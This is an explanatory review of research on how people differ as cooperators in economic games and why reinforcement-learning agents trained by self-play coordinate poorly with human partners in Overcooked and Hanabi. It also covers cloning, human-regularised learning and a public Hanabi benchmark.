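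The results fit less well with theories that explain differences by depth of reasoning. In one common version, the shallowest players choose at random, the next level chooses the best reply to them, and each higher level chooses the best reply to the level below. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns (10 + S) / 2 on average and defecting earns (T + 5) / 2, so the best reply is to cooperate whenever T − S is below 5. That includes every harmony game, no prisoner's dilemma and about half the games of the other two types. None of the groups followed this pattern. Still, deep reasoning has little chance to show in quick choices with a stranger, and more in Hanabi, where players give each other hints.

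The grouping was robust. The same five groups appeared when the researchers left out up to 55% of participants, and the structure disappeared when they shuffled the choices between people. Which group any one person belongs to is much less certain, because participants made on average fewer than four decisions in each kind of game.

### People who keep changing course

Earlier attempts to sort players of repeated public goods games into fixed types left 16% to 32% of players unexplained, under labels such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues argue that a group this large probably contains patterns of its own. They collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

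They first grouped people by the shape of their contributions over time. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two records until they line up as well as possible. A player who stops contributing in round 3 therefore counts as similar to one who stops in round 7. A round-by-round comparison would have put these two in different groups, although they may have done the same thing for the same reason.

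Hausladen and colleagues then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour sensible. Their model gave each player two hidden intentions, one cooperative and one not, each with its own reward, and they estimated how likely players were to switch between them from round to round.

Players in the 10-round games followed six patterns. In one, they persistently free rode. In two others, they kept contributing, in one case even when the rest of the group gave little. In a fourth, they began generously and then stopped abruptly, at any point in the game. In a fifth, they reduced their contributions towards the end. Some of these last players may have been far-sighted free riders, who contribute early so that others keep giving and cut back when few rounds remain, so their partners would see them as willing cooperators until the final rounds.

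The sixth group, the "Switchers", often alternated between high and low contributions and responded only weakly to what others gave. They made up 21.4% of participants. Their share fell as games got longer, from 41% in 7-round games to 34%, 10% and then none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try out both strategies and settle down with experience. But the games of different lengths came from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the decline.

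It is also unclear whether Switchers have changing intentions. They switched about as often as someone tossing a coin every round would, and a model with two hidden intentions will represent such a person as switching between them. The six groups also fit the players loosely. They account for only 29.5% of the variance in the players' records, and 26.9% of players resemble another group more closely than their own. Whether a Switcher is experimenting or choosing at random, one low contribution is weak evidence that the person has given up on cooperation, so a partner still does better to wait than to retaliate.

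### Stability, personality and culture

People's cooperation can vary widely from round to round while its general level stays stable, as with personality traits. Schroeder, Nettle and McElreath (2015), in *Interactions between personality and institutions in cooperative behaviour in humans*, review earlier evidence that differences in cooperativeness last for months and perhaps years. People who cooperate in one economic game also tend to cooperate in others, and their behaviour in the laboratory predicts some of their cooperation outside it. Part of this evidence comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, who argued in 2014 that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general and lasting tendency to cooperate.

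It is less clear how general this tendency is. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that people who contributed more to a public good also gave away more in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Schroeder and colleagues note that another study did not find this strong link. People are also more consistent in how they rank against others than in exactly what they do. The average participant in Barcelona cooperated far more often in harmony games than in prisoner's dilemmas, and whether optimists or pessimists cooperated more depended on whether they were playing a stag hunt or a snowdrift game.

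Personality questionnaires have predicted cooperation poorly, with many failed replications and conflicting results. Schroeder and colleagues suspected that the effect of personality depends on the rules. They had 184 people, mostly students, play ten rounds of a public goods game and then ten more in which a player could punish another by paying one token to take three from them. Without punishment, a player one standard deviation above the average in extraversion gave about half a token less per round than an average player with the same history. When punishment was possible, the estimated gap fell to about 0.15 tokens. The estimates support only the claim that most of the gap closed, although the plotted predictions show extraverts giving more than introverts under punishment.

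More agreeable people gave more only in the first round of each game, before they had seen how the others would behave under the new rules. More neurotic people gave less in both versions. Everyone played the version with punishment second, so experience could explain some of the change between versions. Even if these effects are real, they are small in a game with 20 tokens per round, and an agent would probably learn more from watching its partner play a few rounds than from the partner's personality questionnaire.

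Culture affects how people expect the rules to work. Conditional cooperators and free riders appear in many societies, but Schroeder and colleagues point to cross-cultural experiments in which players in some places did not single out free riders for punishment. Their results came from a British university, where players fined those who contributed little. They therefore predict that extraverts would respond differently to the threat of punishment where contributing does not protect them from fines. If so, an agent that had learned how British students react to this threat could misjudge people elsewhere, even those with the same personality.

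### What changes when players can recognise one another

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies cooperation in Clean Up, which looks more like a video game than an economics experiment. Five players collect apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river and slows apple growth until no apples grow. Anyone can clean the river, but they can't pick apples while cleaning. A player's contribution depends on skill as well as willingness, because cleaning requires moving to the right place and aiming a tool.

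In one experiment, 120 people in groups of five played seven two-minute games under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players had the same colour and people saw only how much they had cleaned themselves. The groups cleaned significantly more and earned more together when players were identifiable. Because the conditions differed in both the colours and the cleaning information shown, the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered.

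Identifiable groups also organised the work differently, taking turns at cleaning rather than giving each player a stretch of river. The more a group took turns, the more it earned. Hughes and colleagues then trained artificial agents with a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a penalty about one fifteenth as strong for cleaning more than the average. Like the human players, these agents cleaned more when they were identifiable, and they took turns.

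The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than dividing the river. When a player leaves the river, the others can see that somebody else will soon have to clean it. To notice the benefit of dividing the river, all five would have to stay in separate places long enough, which rarely happens by chance. If so, people and agents may independently arrive at the same convention when one solution is much easier to find. But the researchers tested people and agents in separate groups, so it remains unknown whether people and agents could have taken turns with each other.

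### When everyone has the same goal

The shared reward in Overcooked-AI and Hanabi removes much of the conflict behind these types. If rewards were shared in the Barcelona experiment, a lone cooperator and the defector would always earn the same amount, so S would equal T. If that amount were between 5 and 10 points, the envious, pessimistic, optimistic and trustful groups would all cooperate under their rules. Likewise, if the four players in the public goods game shared their total earnings equally, each contributed token would raise the total by 0.6, so even a free rider would want to contribute everything.

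Free riding, envy and the fear of exploitation therefore matter mainly when interests partly conflict. But people who share a score may still have different interests. The cook may be bored or care little about the score, in which case she still bears the burden of her own effort.

Players' expectations of each other can make cooperation fail even when they want the same thing. Suppose a team earns 10 points if both players choose A, 5 if both choose B and nothing if their choices differ. If the chance that the partner will choose A is p, choosing A earns 10p on average and choosing B earns 5(1 − p). A player who thinks p is below one third should choose B, although both players would prefer that they both choose A. Depth of reasoning also matters because it affects how players interpret each other's moves.

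Skill matters because a team with a slow or clumsy cook makes fewer soups, and because the best division of work depends on who is good at what. Conventions matter because, without them, two willing and skilful players may both reach for the plates. What a player's type means for cooperation also depends on the task. *Conditional cooperation* (2023) uses "mismatcher" for someone who does the opposite of the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. In the shared kitchen, a mismatcher would be the ideal partner because they would do the jobs the other player isn't doing.

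## Why does an agent trained with one kind of partner fail with another?

In the Coordination Ring layout of Overcooked-AI, two cooks walk round a narrow loop between the onions in one corner and the pots in the opposite one. They avoid each other if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and neither direction is better. Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself, and each cook goes clockwise with probability p. A clockwise trip is free of head-on collisions with probability p, and an anticlockwise trip with probability 1 − p. The network starts with random settings, so p will begin near, but not exactly at, 0.5. If it begins at 0.52, clockwise trips have slightly fewer collisions, so training makes them more common, which reduces their collisions further, and p is soon close to 1. If p had begun at 0.48, the same process would have moved it towards 0.

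Once both copies always go clockwise, they stop meeting head-on, and the agent gets no more practice at dealing with such meetings. The expected return is the sum, over all states s, of

d(s) × r(s)

where d(s) is the average number of time steps that the team spends in state s, and r(s) is the average reward per step there. If d(s) is zero, the agent's behaviour in s has no effect on the return, so training doesn't correct it. The network will still produce an action in that state, but only as a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

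A person who walks anticlockwise makes head-on meetings common again. If the agent keeps walking, the two get stuck, which is another situation it never practised. Carroll and colleagues saw this happen with their self-play agents, which usually worked with only one direction of travel on each part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way.

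In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) expect agents to meet many unfamiliar situations, partly because people change their behaviour once an agent is in use. The average reward in training does not show whether an agent will fail in these situations, because it measures performance only in those that the training partner creates.

### An opponent's mistake and a partner's mistake

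Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go, even though those agents had not trained with people either. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games. In each, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

In the competitive game, whatever the agent wins, the person loses. The agent plans for the person's best reply, so it goes right, expecting the person to then go left and limit it to 3 points. If the person goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7.

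In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because the person can then go right, which earns them 8 points each. If the person mistakenly goes left, they get 1 point each, the lowest payoff in the game. In both games, the agent wrongly assumed that the person would play perfectly. This did no harm in the first game, where the agent scored 4 points more than it expected, but in the second, each player scored 7 points fewer than it expected.

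The same difference holds for larger games. When two players have directly opposed interests, a minimax policy is one that does as well as possible against the worst opponent. It guarantees an average score of

v = the maximum over agents of (the minimum over opponents of S(agent, opponent))

No opponent can push the agent's average below v, so a weak or eccentric opponent can only leave it unchanged or raise it. Self-play in a game such as Go or chess tends towards this kind of policy. In a cooperative game, self-play searches for the two policies that together earn the highest possible return. A different partner can't raise that return and may lower it a great deal.

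A cooperating agent therefore needs to know how its partner is likely to behave. If going right guaranteed 4 points, for example, going left would be better only if the person found the 8-point move more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). In the competitive game, the agent can be sure of its 3 points without estimating how the person will play.

This guarantee holds only for an exact minimax policy. Trained agents only approximate one, so they can overfit to their opponents too. Mixed teams of people and agents have done well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the agents' individual skill more than their coordination with people.

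### Agents with favourite landmarks

The experiment with three agents and three landmarks shows that an agent's failures closely follow gaps in its practice. Matiisen and colleagues rewarded the team for having an agent near each landmark and penalised collisions. After 100,000 training games, the team in their detailed example covered all three landmarks in 48% of games.

For each landmark, the first figure in the table is the share of the trained team's successful games in which the agent covered that landmark. The second is the agent's success rate when two partners with fixed landmarks left only that one free.

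| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

When their favourite landmark was free, all three agents succeeded more often than the trained team, which had a 48% success rate, so the fixed partners were not hard to work with. Agent 1 had covered landmark 2 in a quarter of its team's successful games and still succeeded there 42% of the time. The agents almost always failed at landmarks they had rarely or never covered.

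Matiisen and colleagues tried three changes to the training. The most successful was shuffling the order of the agents before each game. This order determined where each partner's position appeared in an agent's input, so after shuffling, an agent could no longer rely on the partner in a given place to take the same landmark. Agents trained this way did about equally well with one another and with the fixed partners. Compared with the standard method, using one shared network for all three agents gave much worse results with trained partners but better results with fixed ones.

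The third change was to train several versions of each agent from different random starting points. This improved the trained teams' scores but didn't close the gap. Extra partners help little if they all follow the same convention, and the versions of agent 3 probably still learned to cover the same landmark because the versions of the other two agents left it free.

The researchers also looked for signs that the networks represented where other agents were going. For agents trained with shuffling, a simple classifier could predict a partner's final landmark from the network's first layer with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. For agents trained in the standard way, the classifier could do very well just by predicting each agent's favourite landmark, and an agent with such predictable partners has little need to watch what they do.

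### The full Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues measured the loss with more human-like partners. They recorded games of about 1,200 time steps played by pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They dropped games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone, leaving 12 to 17 games per layout. This also removed the weakest pairs, so the models built from the remaining games probably varied less than the public would.

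For each layout, the researchers split the games at random into two sets and cloned a separate model from each. They used one clone for training and kept the other as a human proxy for testing, so that an agent could not score well just by learning the quirks of its test partner. The clones sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them take a random action after three time steps in the same position.

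They compared several kinds of agent:

- One agent learned by self-play.
- Population-based training used three agents that practised with one another. At intervals, an altered copy of the best agent replaced the worst.
- A joint planner worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did.
- The training clone itself also played as an agent.
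- Another agent learned by reinforcement learning with the training clone as its partner. On most layouts it began with self-play, because otherwise it tended to let the clone do all the work.
- A second planner used the training clone to predict its partner's moves.

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the test clone, they struggled to match even the training clone, which only imitated people. The agent trained with the training clone did better with the test clone than all three.

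Some of this loss was unavoidable, since no agent can earn as much with a clumsy partner as with an expert one. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test clone. The self-play agent's total loss then has two parts:

S(self-play, self-play) − S(self-play, clone) = [S(self-play, self-play) − S(gold, clone)] + [S(gold, clone) − S(self-play, clone)]

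The first part reflects the clone's limitations, and the second reflects the self-play agent's failure to work with the clone. For example, if self-play scored 200, the gold standard 150 and the self-play agent with the clone 80, the total loss would be 120 points, with 50 from the first part and 70 from the second.

In the real experiment, the gold standard earned less than the self-play pairs but much more than the self-play agents did with the same clone, so human error and the mismatch both contributed to the loss. The gold standard is itself a trained agent and may fall short of the best response, in which case the mismatch accounts for more of the loss than this comparison shows.

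Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each person with one of three agents on all five layouts. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It beat both in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. However, a peer reviewer noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts.

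The results in each layout depended largely on how well the clone modelled people. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the clone was a good model, and the agent trained with it outscored even pairs of people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent did so from one of the two starting positions, but from the other it left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model, and training with it helped least. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) classes these two layouts among those best suited to testing cooperation, whereas players in Cramped Room can score well without much coordination.

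Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage was smaller with people than in simulation because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when somebody was in the way. People learned to step aside, which the clone could not do. But the researchers improved the training settings after the user study and repeated only the simulations, so some of the difference may come from better-trained agents in the simulations.

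They also removed 41 games from the study. Some were broken, and in others people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would confuse it. An agent that works with the public will meet people like this too, and with the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06).

### When more partners help

If agents fail because they have practised with only one partner, adding partners should help. McKee, Leibo and colleagues tested this in four games in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). They trained agents in populations of one, two, four or eight (and also sixteen in Capture the Flag), then mixed agents from different populations.

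A population's variety was measured as the estimated probability that two agents drawn from it at random would choose different actions in the same state. A value of 0 means all the agents act alike, and 1 means they never choose the same action. Larger populations were more varied in all four games, but the extra variety improved performance in only two.

| Game | The players' task | Who met in the test | Effect of a larger population |
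|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Two cooks earn a shared score | One agent and a partner from another population | Higher scores |
| Capture the Flag | Two teams of two compete | A team from each of two populations | Stronger teams |
| Traffic Navigation | Eight players reach their own goals without colliding | One agent and seven others from another population | None detected |
| HarvestPatch | Six players pick apples, which stop growing back in a patch if nobody leaves any | One agent and five others from another population | None detected |

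In Overcooked and Capture the Flag, performance jumped when populations grew from one agent to two, and each further doubling helped less. In Capture the Flag, Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, rose from 751 for agents trained alone to 936 for populations of two, then more slowly to 1,145 for populations of sixteen. On the usual Elo scale, agents from a population of two would beat agents trained alone about 74% of the time, while agents from a population of sixteen would beat those from a population of eight only about 53% of the time.

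Teammates in Capture the Flag always came from the same population, so the improvement shows that varied practice helps agents against unfamiliar opponents, but not that it helps them work with unfamiliar teammates. The improvement also confirms that overfitting harms agents in competitive games too.

The two null results may have occurred because Traffic Navigation and HarvestPatch depend less on conventions than Overcooked does. A player in Traffic Navigation can treat the others as moving obstacles, and a player in HarvestPatch can pick apples without a partner. The small sample is probably not the reason. McKee and colleagues used only five training runs per population size in these two games, against 20 in Overcooked, but the average scores hardly differed between population sizes. The measure of variety also counts differences that don't matter to a partner. For example, two cooks who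 take different routes to the same pot choose different actions, but the result for the team may be the same.

In these tests, the agents played on the one map they had trained on. In a separate experiment, McKee and colleagues varied the maps and trained each agent only with itself. In Overcooked, pairs of agents scored higher in unfamiliar kitchens the more kitchens either agent had trained in. This gives some support to Carroll and colleagues' idea that practice in many layouts might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. None of the tests included people, so it is unclear whether those ways of coordinating would also work with a human partner.

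### Skill, speed, unfamiliar situations or conventions?

The gold standard shows that low human skill is at most part of the explanation. The experiment with fixed partners rules it out more directly, because those partners did their part perfectly and the agents still failed.

People are also slower than trained agents. The joint planner's score fell sharply with the test clone, and Carroll and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the planner's assumption that its partner would waste no steps. A planner that knew the clone's policy did much better with the same slow partner, so the slowness mattered mainly because the joint planner didn't allow for it.

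It is harder to settle how much unfamiliar states contribute to failure. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it visits more states. This might help the agent cope with people even if the clone behaved nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because agents from population-based training, which should also have been more robust, had the same problem. That is weak evidence, since a population of three, in which copies of the best replace the worst, may contain little variety. The joint planner is a better test because it calculates a new plan from whatever state it is in, so it doesn't depend on having seen that state in training. It still did badly with the clone, although the researchers could test this in only two layouts. Unfamiliar states therefore aren't necessary for failure, but they may make it worse for trained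 agents.

Incompatible conventions alone can cause failure, as with the swerving robots described by Treutlein and colleagues. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* treats incompatibility as a property of pairs. Its method records the score of every pair in a population, which makes it possible to find competent agents that few others can work with.

Conventions and unfamiliar states are hard to separate as causes of failure in trained agents, because an agent's convention determines which states it encounters in training. Shuffling the landmark agents, for example, removed their fixed division of work, but it also gave them practice at covering every landmark.

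### People who differ and people who vary

Differences between people cause problems mainly when a person's convention doesn't match the agent's. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to serve soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with the clone had practised with a model of many people's games, so it had met more than one way of doing the job. It learned to use either pot. In Coordination Ring, it usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions, though it kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to the pot.

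If a person's behaviour varies from one occasion to the next, the agent can't count on them to do their part every time. Suppose relying on the partner earns 20 points if the partner does their part and nothing if they don't, while working alone earns 12. A self-play partner always does its part, so the agent learns to rely on it and may never learn to work alone.

If half of all people always do their part and the other half never do, an agent can soon tell them apart, as in the invented kitchen. It can then rely on the first group and work alone with the second, so its average approaches (20 + 12) / 2, or 16 points. If instead everybody does their part on a random half of occasions, relying on the partner earns 10 points on average, so the agent does best by working alone for 12. The self-play agent earns 10 in both cases. To improve, it has to identify its partner in the first case, but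 in the second it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the partner.

The partners in the landmark experiment differed only in which landmark they took, and each was completely consistent, so differences between partners are enough to make an agent fail. None of these experiments varied a partner's consistency while keeping its preferred convention the same. The closest evidence comes from the planner that used the training clone to predict its partner. To keep the calculation manageable, Carroll and colleagues removed randomness from the planner's and clones' choices of action. When the planner was paired with the test clone, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. A less consistent partner would have helped here, because one random step could have broken the loop.

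## Does training on human data solve the problem?

Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a model that imitated human play, and it outscored the self-play agents. But they built the model from many people's pooled games, like the clone of the ten imaginary cooks. A longer example shows how much worse an agent can perform because it trained with such a model.

Suppose an agent and its partner do a task that lasts ten rounds. In each round, both choose routine A or B at the same time, earning 10 points if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Sixty per cent of people always use A and 40% always use B. A pooled model without memory instead chooses afresh each round, picking A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. An agent that always plays A with this model averages 6 points a round, or 60 in all. An agent that starts with A and then copies its partner's last choice matches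 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 in each later round, so it averages 6 + 9 × 5.2 = 52.8 points in all. Training with the pooled model therefore favours always playing A over copying.

With real people, copying works much better. The agent that always plays A still averages 60 points, earning 100 with six people in ten and nothing with the other four. The copying agent earns 100 with the first group and 90 with the second, an average of 96. Pooling the data made differences between people look like random noise. An agent could have learned to copy if it had trained with separate models of people, each of which kept to one routine for a whole game.

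A clone with memory can avoid this error because it can learn from the records that a player who used A in round one keeps using A. If it draws its first choice at random and then sticks to it, it behaves like a person picked at random from the data. But if the clone always takes its most probable action, as researchers often have it do in tests, it will start with A every time and never use routine B.

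### Reward with a penalty for leaving human play

Clones also make mistakes in situations their data don't cover, and one unusual move can create such a situation. If the risk of this happening is 2% per turn, a 65-turn game has only a 27% chance of staying within situations the data cover. If the risk is 0.5% per turn, the chance is 72%.

Human-regularised reinforcement learning lets a policy practise in those unfamiliar situations while keeping it close to human play. Instead of maximising the return alone, the policy π maximises

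expected return − λ × D(π, clone)

The weight λ sets how much human likeness counts. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. In a given situation it is

D(π, clone) = the sum over actions a of π(a) × log(π(a) / clone(a))

It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows when the agent favours actions that the clone considers unlikely. For a single decision, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to

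clone(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the return the agent expects after action a. Suppose the clone gives a familiar hint 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, and the odd hint is worth one point more. With λ = 10 the agent gives the odd hint about 11% of the time, with λ = 1 about 23%, and with λ = 0.2 about 94%.

The method corrects cloning errors because the agent learns through practice which moves lose points. If the clone spreads its probability evenly across actions, the penalty favours none of them and the agent chooses based on reward. If several actions are about equally good, the penalty favours the one that people use, so the agent has less reason to develop conventions that people don't share. However, if the clone is confidently wrong, the penalty will still push the agent towards the clone's error.

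The method also assumes that future partners share the conventions of the people in the data. If one player in twenty uses a convention, a pooled clone will give it a probability of about 5%, and the penalty will discourage the agent from using it. This happens even when the agent's partner uses that convention, unless the clone can recognise such a player from the game so far.

### Agents and human experts with the same strangers

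*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach in Hanabi. It used about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, an online board game site, without filtering out bad ones. These games averaged a score of 15.9. A model trained to imitate the players' moves scored 19.7 when playing with itself, partly because it always took its most probable action and so avoided many of the slips that individual players make.

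Hu and colleagues saw two problems with training an ordinary best response to this clone. A model of mostly middling players is a poor substitute for strong ones, and reinforcement learning may discover odd moves that make this particular network play better but would confuse a person. Their best response averaged 23.2 points with the clone, which they thought suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

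Their alternative had three steps. First, they modelled players of different strengths. A program simulated how the game might continue after each possible move, then chose a move using the formula above. A large λ kept its play close to ordinary human play, and a small λ made it stronger. The researchers generated 250,000 games with λ drawn from values around 1, 2, 5 or 10, and trained a network to imitate the play at each setting. Second, they trained an agent with this network as its partner, penalising the agent slightly for departing from the original clone's play. The partner's setting changed between games but not during them. Third, in games with people, the agent also simulated continuations before each move, and departed from its trained policy only if another move looked much better.

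Skill is the only difference between people that this partner model represents, and it stays fixed within a game, as the copying example requires. But the partners at every skill setting stay close to the same clone, so they add little variety in conventions.

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, social media advertisements and Hanabi forums. Each tester played one game with a human expert, one with the ordinary best response and one with the regularised agent, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. All players had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents.

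| Testers, by their own rating | Average with a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. Both agents did have higher average scores, but the regularised agent's lead of 2.6 points over the experts is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the games are treated as independent. The difference between the two agents is far too small to show that either is better.

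Human experts did very well with one another and badly with beginners. Hu and colleagues note that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so their practice may have had effects similar to self-play. The agents had learned from a broader public that included few experts, and they did relatively well with that public. Both people and agents seem to have worked best with the kind of partner they had practised with.

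In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 for every point. The regularised agent averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and achieved a perfect score in 32% of them. The ordinary best response averaged 21.2 points over 111 games, with a perfect score in 23%. Neither difference was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 for the average and p = 0.058 for perfect scores). The researchers could not afford to test the three steps separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill levels, the penalty or the extra search produced the higher scores.

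### A public test with imitation people

Such experiments are slow and expensive, and other researchers can't easily repeat them. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built human proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, the website of the community that uses the H-Group conventions. They released only 3,079 of these games, including 1,858 two-player games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

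The researchers trained two proxies for each number of players. Each began as a clone with memory, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for deviating from the clone's behaviour. They reversed the order of the two policies in the penalty's KL formula, which makes the penalty especially large when a proxy drops a move that the clone considers likely. In two-player games with themselves, the clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, while the proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points. In three-player games, the clones scored zero in 76% and 66% of games, and the proxies in less than 0.4%.

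Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people. The proxies worked well with the original clones in most games, though some pairings failed completely. On unseen two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, a few percentage points below the clones' rate, and the human move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about the cards they played. When the researchers examined one game move by move, most of the mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might.

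These checks compare the proxies with the clones or with community-wide averages, so the proxies could pass without covering the range of players. The two proxies for each game size also learned from the same data and differ mainly in network design and training settings, not in the people they represent. Dizdarević and colleagues call testing with real people the ultimate validation, but they had not yet tested the proxies this way.

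They also trained an agent from the same clone with no penalty. In three-player games, it scored 4.0 with copies of itself and 6.9 with two proxies, while the clone scored 7.2 and 18.9. This suggests the penalty preserved conventions the proxies share with the clone. But the unpenalised agent was still improving when training ended, and other settings did not cause the same collapse, so some of its weakness may have come from poor training.

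### The leaderboard

Teams that enter the challenge register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train with them. Dizdarević and colleagues published these first two-player results in 2025:

| Agent | Human Hanabi data | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, which trains agents to rely less on private conventions | None | 21.04 | 22 |
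| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many self-play partners | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play, which discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent conventions | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Human-regularised learning | Released games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Written description of the conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
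| DeepSeek-R1 | None in the prompt | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| *For reference:* the proxies themselves | All games | 22.76 | 23 |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 23 |

Off-belief learning used no human data, yet it beat every method that used the released games. Human data is therefore not the only way to learn conventions that this community can work with, and a better training method may help more than a small amount of human data.

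Imitating people and working with them turned out to be different skills. A good partner doesn't have to move as a person would, as long as people can work with its moves. An optional part of the challenge measures how much probability an agent gives to the moves that people made. The small clone did best at this among the ranked agents but had the lowest score in play. The best response trained on the released games came second in play but chose the same move as the person only about 25% of the time.

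The DeepSeek-R1 results date from early 2025 and cover only 100 games for each prompt, compared with 1,000 for the other agents. Its median of 0 in two-player games means it lost all three lives at least half the time. The description of the conventions helped in two-player games but made little difference in three-player games, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.6 points with it and 14.4 without, slightly ahead of every agent trained on the released games.

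Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) have since tested language models more thoroughly, though only with one another. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, 17 models played Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in teams of two. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard because teams kept their points after losing all three lives and the models usually played with copies of themselves. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Ramesh and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 points on another benchmark. When they put one stronger model in a team of weaker ones, the team's score was between those of the two models' own teams instead of collapsing, as it often does with self-play agents. That is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and all the models they name date from 2025 or earlier.

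### How much data, and whose

A best response to a clone of all the games scored 22.59, about 3 points more than a best response to a clone of only the released games. The gap was larger with three players, at 18.80 against 11.89. A clone of the released two-player games predicted 46% of human moves, against 67% for a clone of the full set, so agents trained on the released games had a much less accurate partner to practise with. The score of 22.59 is somewhat inflated, however, because the proxies in the test were developed from clones of the same data. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by cloning their training and test partners from separate games.

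Human-regularised learning also needs a good clone. Its proxies scored 22.76 when trained with the full data but only 12.76 with the released games, well below the ordinary best response to a small clone. With three players and the released games, the regularised agent scored higher than the best response (14.03 versus 11.89). Dizdarević and colleagues used different kinds of network for the two methods, so neither result isolates the effect of the regularisation penalty.

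More data matters most for conventions that people seldom use. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) examined the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. Among plays that fit this pattern after a colour hint, only 6% failed in human games, but 70% would fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view.

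Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released games to see whether it would keep this skill. The clone kept the most common convention of playing a card immediately after a colour hint points to it. But when it played a card after a colour hint about a different card, it succeeded no more often than the literal odds. In the 1,752 released games they analysed, players played an unhinted card after any hint about another card only 229 times. At the same rate, the full two-player collection would contain about 13,000 such plays.

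The loss may be partly due to the clone's partner. The clone was too erratic to play with itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with an off-belief learning agent that almost never uses the finesse. Even if the clone had learned the convention, it might have followed it and still failed because its partner didn't share it. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and may have kept such conventions.

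A larger collection from the same website still comes from the same community. Its members learn their conventions from a published guide, and Fukushima and Puphal found that even pairs who were nearly strangers did much better than the literal odds. Two new players from this community can therefore start with a lot in common, unlike two people from the general public.

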